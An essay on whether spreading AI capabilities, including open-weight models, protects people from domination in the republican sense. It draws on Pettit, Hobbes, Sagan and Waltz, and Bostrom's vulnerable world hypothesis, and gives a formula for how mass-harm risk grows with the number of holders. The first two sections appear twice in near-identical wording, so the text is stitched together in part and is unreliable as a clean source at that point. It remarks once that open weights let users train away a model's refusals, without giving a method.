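# Offense-Dominant Technology and the Case for Spreading Capabilities to Prevent Domination

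## Domination, and why spreading capabilities looks like a remedy

Offense-dominant technology is technology with which causing harm is much easier than preventing it, even when both sides have it. It complicates one of the older strategies for protecting political freedom, which is to spread power widely enough that nobody can rule the rest. People now apply that strategy to artificial intelligence. If a few companies or governments hold the most capable systems, everyone else may end up needing their permission to act, and the obvious remedy is to let everyone have such systems. But a capability that helps people resist domination may also help them kill a great many others, in which case spreading it gives that option to anyone who wants it.

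### Living under a kindly master

The freedom at stake here comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city republics to the American Revolution. Republicans in this tradition object mainly to domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere in your choices at will, even if they never use it. They therefore understand freedom as non-domination, the condition in which no one has such uncontrolled power over you.

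In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, a Persuasion interview by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the philosopher Philip Pettit retells a standard Roman example. A slave outwits his gentle, gullible master and does nearly everything he likes. The Romans still counted him unfree, because he could do what he liked only as long as his master allowed it. Their word *dominatio* meant only that a master existed. On the rival view, which Pettit traces to Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century, you are free to the extent that nobody actually interferes with you, so this slave would be largely free.

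The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two implications of the rival view. On this view, a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and so escapes more whippings. A colony whose imperial rulers mostly neglect it becomes less free at independence if its new government passes more laws than the old one did. Most people balk at both conclusions. Republicans think this is because the slave and the colony were both under the power of someone who could have treated them differently, and only the colony escaped that power.

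The most recent statement of the definition is in Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University law colloquium. An agent interferes in someone else's choice among several options by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically the same option with a penalty attached), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. The agent dominates the choice by having the power to interfere more or less at will. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government lets the worker speak at election time. The worker has latitude but no liberty, because the choice is still subject to the employer's will.

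To dominate a *person*, and not just a particular choice, a power must reach into the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing your own affairs, communicating, moving house and making contracts. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People are secure enough when each can look the others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This standard requires far less than complete protection. Trivial penalties do not count as protection, but the prospect of losing face is sometimes enough to hold the richer neighbor back.

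"At will" here means *unchecked*, whether or not the power does any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but on terms she set, so he does not dominate her. Some republicans think effective public rules are enough to make a power non-arbitrary. Others insist that the people subject to it must control it themselves. On either view, even a large power is not necessarily a dominating one.

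Several philosophers hold that non-domination is just another name for *secure* non-interference, so what matters is how likely others are to interfere with you. Niko Kolodny also objects in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that if the mere possibility of interference makes you unfree, then any group of people who could gang up on you already dominates you, and nobody is free.

Pettit answers Kolodny with a distinction. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* such an agent will come along. Both give you reason to worry, in proportion to how probable the interference is. But the existing agent also gives you a second reason, however small the probability, because you are already under its power. A crowd becomes such an agent only when its members know they would have one another's backing, like hostile racists in a café who each know that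 the others would join in.

I think this is a good answer, though it means that the same people with the same clubs can start to dominate you just by finding out that they agree.

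## Domination, and why spreading capabilities looks like a remedy

Technology is offense-dominant when using it to cause harm is much easier than preventing that harm, even when both sides have it. Such technology complicates one of the older ways to protect political freedom, which is to keep power in many hands so that nobody becomes strong enough to rule the rest. People now apply this idea to artificial intelligence. If a few companies or governments hold the most capable systems, everyone else may end up depending on their permission to live as they choose, and the obvious remedy is to let everyone have such systems. But a capability that helps someone resist a bully may also help them kill a great many people, in which case spreading it gives that option to anyone who wants it.

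### Living under a kindly master

The freedom at stake here is the kind valued in republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city republics to the American Revolution. Republicans in this tradition object above all to domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they ever use it. They therefore define freedom as non-domination, the condition in which no one holds such uncontrolled power over you.

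In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the philosopher Philip Pettit retells a stock Roman example. A slave has a gentle, gullible master, whom he outwits, and does nearly everything he likes. The Romans still considered him unfree, because he could do what he liked only as long as the master allowed it. Their word *dominatio* meant only that a master existed. On the rival view, which Pettit traces to Jeremy Bentham, you are free to the extent that nobody actually interferes with you, so this slave would be largely free.

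The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two implications of the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference. A slave who avoids more whippings by learning to read his master's moods becomes freer as his insight improves. A colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone becomes less free when it wins independence, if its new government passes more laws than the old one did. Many people find both conclusions hard to accept, and republicans think they can explain why. The slave and the colony were both subject to someone who could have chosen to interfere more, and only the colony escaped that power.

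Pettit (2026) gives the most recent statement of the definition of domination in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University law colloquium. An agent interferes in someone else's choice among several options by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically the same option with a penalty attached), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. An agent who has the power to do such things more or less at will dominates the choice, even without using that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker has latitude but no liberty, because the choice still depends on the employer's will.

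Power over someone dominates the *person*, rather than just a particular choice, only if it reaches into their basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing your own affairs, communicating, moving house and making contracts. Under Pettit's proposed eyeball test, people have enough protection when each can look the others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This falls well short of total insulation. Trivial penalties do not count, and sometimes the prospect of losing face is enough to hold a richer neighbor back.

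"At will" here means unchecked, whether or not the power does any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her, but only on terms she set, so he does not dominate her. Some republicans think that effective, publicly known rules are enough to make a power non-arbitrary. Others insist that the people subject to it must themselves control it. On either view, someone can have great power over others without dominating them.

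Several philosophers hold that non-domination is only a roundabout name for *secure* non-interference, so what matters is how likely somebody is to interfere with you. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny objects instead that if the mere possibility of interference makes you unfree, then any group of people who could gang up on you already dominates you, and nobody is free.

Pettit answers Kolodny with a distinction that matters for dangerous technology. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or only possible *that* such an agent will emerge. Both give you reason to worry, in proportion to how probable the interference is. But an existing agent gives you a second reason, however small the probability, because you are already under its power. A crowd becomes such an agent only when its members know they would back one another, as when each hostile racist in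 a café knows that the others would join in. The answer holds up, but it implies that the same people with the same weapons can start to dominate you merely by finding out that they agree.

### Two ways to be rid of a master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit identified two protections against domination. Reciprocal power makes people's resources equal enough that each can resist or deter the others. Constitutional provision has a public authority, itself bound by law and popular control, remove anyone's power to interfere at will. Both can protect employees. Workers who unionize can answer an employer's threats with their own, and a statute against firing without cause weakens the employer's threat whether or not anyone organizes. Pettit calls for both the union and the statute in the Persuasion interview, though in *Republicanism* he doubted that reciprocal power alone could be enough.

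An obvious weakness of constitutional provision is that the authority itself could become the worst master of all. Pettit divides this danger into three powers that a state might have: to stop people from leaving, to single out individuals for bad treatment, and to impose whatever general laws it likes. Citizens can curb the first with a constitutional right to leave, and the second with the rule of law and independent courts. To curb the third, they need elections and the standing ability to contest decisions in court, in the press and in the street. The arrangement works well enough if someone who loses out, say because the state builds a prison near their home, has reason to think it was just tough luck and not necessarily the work of a hostile will.

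### Why AI revives the first protection

All of that presupposes that the law can reach the powerful party, and some powerful parties are hard to reach. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, counts stronger states, multinational corporations and bodies such as the World Bank among the agents that can dominate an entire people. For instance, a corporation might threaten to move abroad unless the government cuts its taxes or relaxes environmental rules. If a state takes orders from outside, its people do not really control it, so they lose their freedom at home too.

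*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the complaint to AI, specifically to the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because ads for rings would otherwise appear across his devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed his behavior even though nobody has interfered with him. The firms behind such algorithms operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can follow, so neither users nor states can easily hold them to account. Users lack what Hamilton, borrowing from Pettit, calls *antipower*, or reciprocal power over those who govern their lives.

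The ring is weak evidence of domination, since the shopper can escape with two clicks. And Hamilton mostly wants accountability, which is closer to constitutional provision than to arming the users. But the same worry applies to much stronger systems. Suppose a handful of firms or states control AI that does a large share of a society's programming, research, planning and security work. They could cut a rival off, read what others ask, break into others' networks, or, at the extreme, help a small group seize a government. Even if they did none of these things, others would still be subject to their power. Pettit recalls in the Persuasion interview that the American colonists were in a similar position in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but at the same time declared that it had the right to tax them as it wished.

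If everyone has a comparable system, a threat to cut you off loses its force because you have your own copy. You can defend against a break-in with tools as good as the intruder's, and check a slanted answer from one system against another. This is reciprocal power, and it seems to require unusually little sacrifice. Equalizing land means taking it from somebody, whereas copying software takes away only the original owner's monopoly. These advantages help explain why the idea attracts people who distrust both companies and governments, and why Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has called for mandating it.

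Diffusion is the spread of a capability to many independent holders. People tend to forget that the holders must be independent, and this requirement is why the manner of access matters so much. An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set through training and which determine how the model responds. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and modify it, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the file afterwards. With hosted access, the file stays on the provider's servers. Users send requests over the internet and get back results, and the provider can monitor the traffic, block some requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model altogether.

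If a billion people have accounts on one company's model, the capability is therefore widely *used* but hardly diffused. Hamilton quotes a line in which Pettit asks both for open doors and for the absence of any doorkeeper who could close one with little or no penalty. A company that hosts a model is a doorkeeper. Open weights remove that doorkeeper but leave others, because users still need chips and electricity and still depend on someone to publish the next model. Access to the same weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, since a firm that can run a million copies of a model has far more power than a household that can run one.

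But a provider that controls access can also turn away a poisoner. The law might let a provider cut people off only for stated reasons and subject to appeal, which would make its position more like Bob's with the keys. Once the weights are published, there is no provider for the law to constrain, and all the safety has to come from somewhere else.

### A hundred neighbors

How much that matters depends on what the capability does. The offense-defense balance is the resources needed to attack successfully relative to those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

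If a hundred neighbors each own a shield and a club, a bad-tempered one can hurt somebody, but the shield blunts the blow and other people come running, so the harm is limited to a few bruises. One more armed neighbor, even a nasty one, therefore adds little danger. If only one household had owned a club, giving clubs and shields to the other ninety-nine would have made them freer, because they could then stand up to that household.

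If a hundred neighbors each own a device that can kill all the others, and no shield works against it, their holdings are as equal as before. But each neighbor can now kill ninety-nine others, which makes 9,900 cases of one person living under another's power, compared with ninety-nine if only one neighbor had a device. This remains true even if most of the neighbors are decent and the dangerous one is poor and friendless. Pettit notes that someone without much power in general can still dominate you, as a mugger does when an opportunity comes along, and the device makes that opportunity permanent. The neighbors also face the risk of being killed, which, unlike domination, does vary with how likely someone is to use a device. Everybody's survival now depends on the least restrained person in the village. At the scale of a civilization, this is the fear behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's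 vulnerable world hypothesis.

Most real capabilities are more dangerous than the club and less dangerous than the device. General-purpose AI is hard to place between them because one model may be useful for very different jobs. It might help a hospital find security holes in its network and help somebody else work on a pathogen. Whether everyone should have access therefore depends on the capability. The question for each one is when wide access protects people from domination and when it leaves them all at the mercy of the few who would use it for mass harm. Answering it takes five judgments.

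1. Does equal power protect? Having what a would-be master has may let you block him or deter him, or it may only let you hurt him back.
2. How many people could cause mass harm with it? This depends on how many would want to, and on what still stands in their way once they have the capability, such as skill, materials or money.
3. Does defense keep up? Attackers and defenders both get the capability, and what counts is who gains more from it, and how soon.
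4. What does restriction cost? Somebody has to decide who may have the capability and then enforce the decision, and that somebody acquires just the kind of power that diffusion was meant to break up. Restriction also buys little if people can get an equivalent by another route.
5. How should its developers release it? They can publish the weights, host the model, let selected defenders have it before the public does, or hold it back, and only the first of these is impossible to undo.

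## Checking whether equal power to harm protects anyone

Giving everyone a capability so that each can resist the rest could deter attacks in two ways, and advocates often don't say which they mean. Strategists call the first deterrence by denial: you can block my attack, so I gain nothing by attacking, whatever I feel about you. The second is deterrence by punishment, where my attack succeeds but you can hurt me back. When the capability is a power to cause mass harm and nobody has a defense against it, holding it equally can deter attacks only through punishment.

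### What a threat of retaliation needs

Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack, expects retaliation with probability p, and would lose L if retaliation came. The attacker can expect to lose more than it gains as long as p × L is greater than G.

Several conditions must hold for p and L to stay high. The victim, or somebody acting for the victim, must know who attacked and still be able to retaliate after the first strike, which nuclear planners call a second-strike capability. The attacker must have something to lose. The parties must also be few enough to monitor one another, because retaliation depends on knowing who has the weapon and who is preparing to use it. The nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, while a thousand holders would make 499,500. Anyone able to monitor all thousand would also have an alarming amount of power.

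An anonymous attacker brings p close to zero. Retaliating against the wrong suspect is worse than doing nothing, because it starts a second fight. A suicidal attacker already expects to lose most of what retaliation could take, so L is small, though perhaps not zero if the attacker cares about a family or a cause that will outlive the attack. An attacker whose first strike destroys the victim's weapons also escapes retaliation. If whoever strikes first wins, even people with no other motive to attack have a reason to do so when they suspect that others fear an attack from them.

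MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* retells a case from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt in which nearly all of this goes wrong at once. In a Wild West town, everyone is a superb shot. Whoever shoots first almost always kills, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the killing. The townspeople are perfectly equal in power, but a gun protects its owner only if the owner shoots first.

### Hobbes's equals and nuclear states

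Thomas Hobbes built a theory of politics on people's equal power to harm each other. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he observed that, without a government, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest," either by secret scheming or by joining with others. He thought this equality would make people enemies. People with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, neither backs down. Each then has reason to fear the other, and the most reasonable precaution is to strike early and keep subduing people until nobody left is a threat. Even those who would be content with less power have to do the same, because they cannot survive for long on defense alone.

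This argument assumes that people are equally vulnerable. If they were equally hard to kill, those content with what they have would not need to attack others to be safe. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to overawe everybody, but a republican would object that people would then be certain to have a master, when before they only risked having one of many.

Hobbes noticed a partial exception. Kings also keep their weapons pointed at each other and spy on neighboring countries, but their subjects can still work, so the result is less miserable. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had a long argument about whether equal power to destroy can keep the peace among states, and set out their positions in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

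Waltz held that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. Leaders start conventional wars because they can convince themselves that victory will be easy, but nobody could believe that about a nuclear war. A country needs only a few warheads that its enemy can't be sure of destroying, so even poor states can deter rich ones. Rulers don't have to be wise or kind for this to work, because even the cruelest want to stay in power and have a country left to rule.

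Sagan replied that military organizations control nuclear weapons and have their own habits and interests, so states lack the kind of control this argument assumes. Officers tend to favor preventive war, which makes the years before a rival completes its arsenal dangerous. Left to themselves, they may also neglect the tedious and expensive work of making their forces able to survive a first strike. Military organizations also have accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

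In 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil. Sagan saw this as evidence that new nuclear states still gamble. Waltz pointed out that the fighting stayed small. The case supports both views. The history of nuclear deterrence also covers only a handful of countries over a few decades.

Whoever is right in this dispute, little of Waltz's optimism carries over to a capability that private individuals can hold. Waltz was writing about a small number of states that can be located, have cities to lose, and have rulers who want to stay in power. Deterrence depends on those conditions. Sagan's worries carry over much better, because accidents require no ill will and so every new holder adds to the risk, including those who mean no harm.

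### Unfree, or only in danger

So equal power to kill may leave everyone vulnerable to attack by strangers. Whether that vulnerability is *domination* is a separate question. The answer matters because an objection to domination, unlike one to danger, doesn't weaken as an attack becomes less likely.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus tested the idea that possible interference is enough to make people less free with an example that *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* examines at length. In the example, a former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. He never used them, and hardly anyone knew about them. Gaus agreed that this made the rest of us less secure, but it seemed absurd to him to say that it also made us less *free*, and that we became freer when the general gave up his hobby.

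*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts the conclusion that Gaus found absurd. The general could have fired whenever he liked, no institution was monitoring him, and only his lack of interest held him back. Some republicans try to avoid this result by saying that domination requires a social relationship, in which people have to take each other into account. The paper answers that someone can dominate you by manipulating options you don't know about, so you can be dominated without knowing it. It treats the general as a symptom of missing institutions, which seems right whether or not we call his victims dominated.

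The critics who think that only the *probability* of interference matters also argue that if the mere power to interfere made people unfree, every mugger and every dictator with a bomb would make everyone unfree all the time. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, answers that probability matters in some cases and not in others. A slaveholder has the support of courts, customs and other slaveholders, so he dominates the slave however unlikely he is to use his power. A mugger in a country with effective laws has no such support and has reason to fear punishment, so he doesn't dominate the public, even though he may get lucky. A racist police officer is in between, because his colleagues may or may not cover for him. The people he could hurt are unfree in proportion to the probability that he will find accomplices.

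This works well for muggers. But it relies on the fact that hardly anyone can subject others by personal strength alone, and Laborde sets aside the case of a giant who could, calling it a fantasy. A weapon of mass harm that one person can build and use makes its owner something like that giant. He needs no accomplices, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter him if he is willing to die.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) examine the act of exposing someone to risk. They discuss Google's trials of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where a car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother complained. On their account, the company wronged the residents even if it never hurt them, because it could decide at its own discretion, and with little prospect of penalty, how safe their streets would be.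 People whose safety depends on somebody else's decision to publish a dangerous capability can make the same complaint.

Maheshwari and Nyholm also hold that equal power to harm does not prevent domination. Two drunk drivers hurtling toward each other each gain power over the other's life, so each dominates the other. One objection is that this account counts far too many things as domination, including ordinary driving and throwing a frisbee in the park. They reply that such risks do involve something like domination, but that the benefits can outweigh it. But if nearly everyone is always dominating nearly everyone else a little, we can no longer use domination to identify which risks are intolerable. We again have to ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what we get in return.

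MacRae denies that equals can dominate each other. People who can all kill each other are not one another's inferiors or servants, and none of them has the special need to flatter that comes with having a master. Anyone who calls their situation domination has to give up much of what made the concept attractive. On this view, the hundred neighbors with their deadly devices don't dominate each other, even though any of them could be killed on any day. That may well be the right use of the word, but it would mean that a village could abolish domination and still be a terrible place to live.

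To extort obedience with a weapon, its holder has to make a demand, convince people that he can carry out the threat, and convince them that he will hold back if they comply. He can then steer their choices, as a master does. Gaus's general could have sent his terms to a government, and from then on nobody would have hesitated to say that he dominated it. People can fear someone who simply wants everyone dead, but they can't obey him, because he makes no demand they could meet in exchange for being spared.

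The power to extort therefore fits the idea of domination much better than a bare power to destroy, which is better described as danger. The same weapon can provide both powers, but the threat of retaliation works much better against extortion than against destruction. An extortionist wants something, so he usually has something to lose, and he has to contact his victim. A destroyer, such as a member of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, may have nothing to lose and doesn't have to contact anyone. Giving everyone the weapon to prevent domination would give them some protection from people who want to rule them, but would also put them at greater risk from people who have no interest in ruling.

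### Crowds, and people who don't need one

Equal individual strength has another weakness, the one behind Kolodny's objection: people can combine. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a strong young Dalit, a member of the Indian castes once treated as untouchable, who carries a knife to a village well that upper castes also use. He can handle any single attacker, but not several. Simpson builds this kind of case into an argument that nobody can be free in the republican sense:

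1. You are free only if something outside other people's wills stops them from interfering with you. Their kindness or good morals don't count.
2. The state can stop private individuals, but this gives it the power to interfere with everyone.
3. The people must therefore be able to control the state, by voting and protesting and, if it comes to that, by revolution.
4. No citizen can make a revolution alone. The people hold this power together, even before they organize, just as holidaymakers on a beach can form a chain and rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone.
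5. If loose groups can hold real powers in this way, they hold them over individuals too. Three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave, have power over him even if all three are kind.
6. Only the group's own restraint protects the individual, and by the first step that doesn't count. So citizens strong enough to resist a government are strong enough to dominate any one of their number.

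A republican who denies that the three kind masters dominate the slave also seems forced to deny that the people have power over the state. Simpson concludes that we should drop the first step and admit that freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) challenge the move from the fourth step to the fifth, using the same distinction that Pettit uses against Kolodny. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening and could be overpowered by any two of her neighbors acting together. Perhaps two of them would like to do it, but neither knows about the other's wish, and they have no plan for where and when to meet. Sounding out a neighbor is risky, because most would be appalled. Until two people share both the knowledge and a plan, they are only a *potential* team. A *capable* team already has both and would need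 only the wish to attack.

In a healthy democracy, the people can be a capable team against the government but not against the jogger. Citizens know that others will back them if they protest against an abuse of power, and civic groups are ready to organize them. The norms that support such protests would also turn people against anyone who tried to raise a mob against a random individual.

This reply is strong for a well-functioning democracy but less reassuring in the case of the three masters. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily team up, but say he fears domination that might soon exist rather than domination that already exists. That distinction may be of little help to the slave. Simpson published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019), the same year.

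The jogger is safe because her attackers would need each other. Hobbes said that the weak could kill the strong by secret scheming or by joining with others, and Lovett and Pettit deal with the joining. If a weapon lets one person do what used to take a crowd, he doesn't have to sound out his neighbors or risk approaching the wrong one. The norms that would have stopped the mob from forming may not restrain him. Spreading such a weapon removes one of the main reasons ordinary people can live safely among strangers.

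### Locks instead of guns

Equal power to *defend* avoids most of these problems because it works by blocking attacks. A good lock stops a burglar even if nobody can identify him or he doesn't care whether he lives. Defenders can also wait, since striking first is no longer decisive, and this removes the reason Hobbes's modest people had for attacking. Extortion fails too, because victims have no good reason to pay to avoid a threat they can block.

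Defensive power also weakens Simpson's argument, which assumes that the people's power to resist the state is the same kind of power that a mob has over an individual. That is true of offensive power, since a million armed citizens can march on the palace or on one unpopular family. But if a million households can each keep the police from reading their letters, that doesn't enable them to read anyone else's, even if they join together. Simpson allows that citizens can resist alone in some ways, such as by withholding taxes.

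Spreading defenses has limits. People who can refuse a government's demands may still be unable to remove it without elections, courts and sometimes mass protests. Strong locks also protect criminals from lawful searches. A defense protects everyone only if everyone has it. If only one state could stop incoming missiles, it could fire its own without fearing retaliation, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict their missile defenses.

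## Estimating how many people could cause mass harm

When there is no effective defense against a dangerous capability, safety depends on how many people have it and how many of them would use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that technology might one day make the number who would use it fatally large, even though nearly everybody is decent. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not careful policy, and notes that technologies cannot be uninvented.

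### Nuclear bombs from glass and a battery

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to build a bomb.

In this version of history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to close every university physics department. Expelled students speculate about the reason until some of them work it out, and scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and summarily execute people for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this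 the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

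- States can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states have vital security interests.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

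Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even if the default condition persists. He doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern every technology that people might ever invent. Even a long record of safety is limited evidence of safety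 in the future. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them could use a spark and a little oxygen to start a fire that would spread across the planet, consuming the sand and the air. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anybody suspecting it. It also shows that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings, since people on Earth can manage fire with fire engines and building codes.

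Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn metaphor "seems to beg the question" by assuming part of its conclusion. If inventions arrive like random draws, governments can only react to them, and surveillance looks like the only general remedy. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good car mechanic, who knows which groups of parts tend to fail and doesn't need to monitor all of them.

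This is fair criticism of the urn metaphor, which Bostrom himself loosens by supposing that the balls' textures give clues to their color. But the hypothesis doesn't depend on the metaphor. Szilard knew exactly what he had found, but knowing didn't help him. A good map of the most dangerous technologies would also greatly interest the apocalyptic residual.

A more serious worry is that the word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis circular. If a civilization survives a terrible technology, a defender can always say that the civilization must have left the default condition far enough. The hypothesis is more useful as a set of questions about a particular capability, because we can at least try to estimate how many people would use it and what would stop them.

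### Which dangers come from spreading a capability

Spreading a capability matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm, which may mean the loss of a city, or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same team could, with the same effort, make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

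A Type-2a vulnerability can exist without diffusion, because it requires only a few powerful actors who are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time. As in Schmidt's Wild West town, each side would have been safe only if it shot first. Because this situation gives quite ordinary leaders a reason to launch, even a handful of them is a concern. A handful would be much less worrying if only one in a million of those able to launch a first strike would choose to. Confining a capability to two rival governments doesn't remove their incentive to strike first, so it may remove a Type-1 danger but leave a Type-2a danger in place.

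In the other two types, no one wants to cause destruction. In Type-2b, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up, as in a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. In Type-0, careful people use a technology with a hidden risk. American scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had misjudged the role of one lithium isotope. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in that calculation and not in the earlier one that concluded a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

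### A hundred holders or a hundred million

For a Type-1 capability, a short formula connects the number of holders to the risk. If each of N holders has a chance q of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to cause mass harm whatever the punishment. If one in a million holders of the technology would, and a tenth of those succeed each year, then q, the yearly chance that a given holder causes mass harm, is one in ten million.

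| Holders | Yearly chance of at least one success | The same if defenders stop 99 percent of attempts that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |

Disaster is very unlikely if a hundred people have the capability and nearly certain if a hundred million do, even when each person is equally trustworthy. The risk depends almost entirely on the number of people with the capability (N) multiplied by each person's yearly chance of causing a disaster (q), so stopping 99 percent of attempts lowers it as much as giving the capability to a hundred times fewer people. Access can therefore widen without raising the risk only if defenses improve in proportion. The risk also accumulates over time, so a yearly chance of 9.5 percent becomes about 63 percent over ten years.

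The formula assumes that holders succeed or fail independently, but they may not. Suppose everyone uses the same method, which has a 50 percent chance of not working, and q is twice as high if it does work, so the average stays the same. The risk from a million holders hardly changes, at about 9 percent, but the risk from a hundred million falls from near certainty to 50 percent, because half the time they all fail. Attacks may also inspire other attacks. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city with an easy nuclear weapon, the idea would occur to many more people.

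The formula also assumes that one success is enough. This would be true of an agent that kills billions, but not of a bomb that destroys one city. With a hundred million holders and the same q, attackers would destroy ten cities a year, so destroying hundreds would take decades. They wouldn't have to coordinate or even know about one another.

The value of q also changes as N grows. The first hundred holders of a capability may be government laboratories with guards and background checks, but once there are a hundred million holders, they may include anyone who wants it. The formula still works approximately if q is the average across all holders, but an average taken from early, carefully chosen holders will be too low for the public.

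Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 percent, whereas halving q would roughly halve the smaller risks in the table. The difference arises because he considers a capability that average individuals already have and assumes that nobody knows beforehand how destructive it will be. If it lets one person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed for devastation is then just as uncertain.

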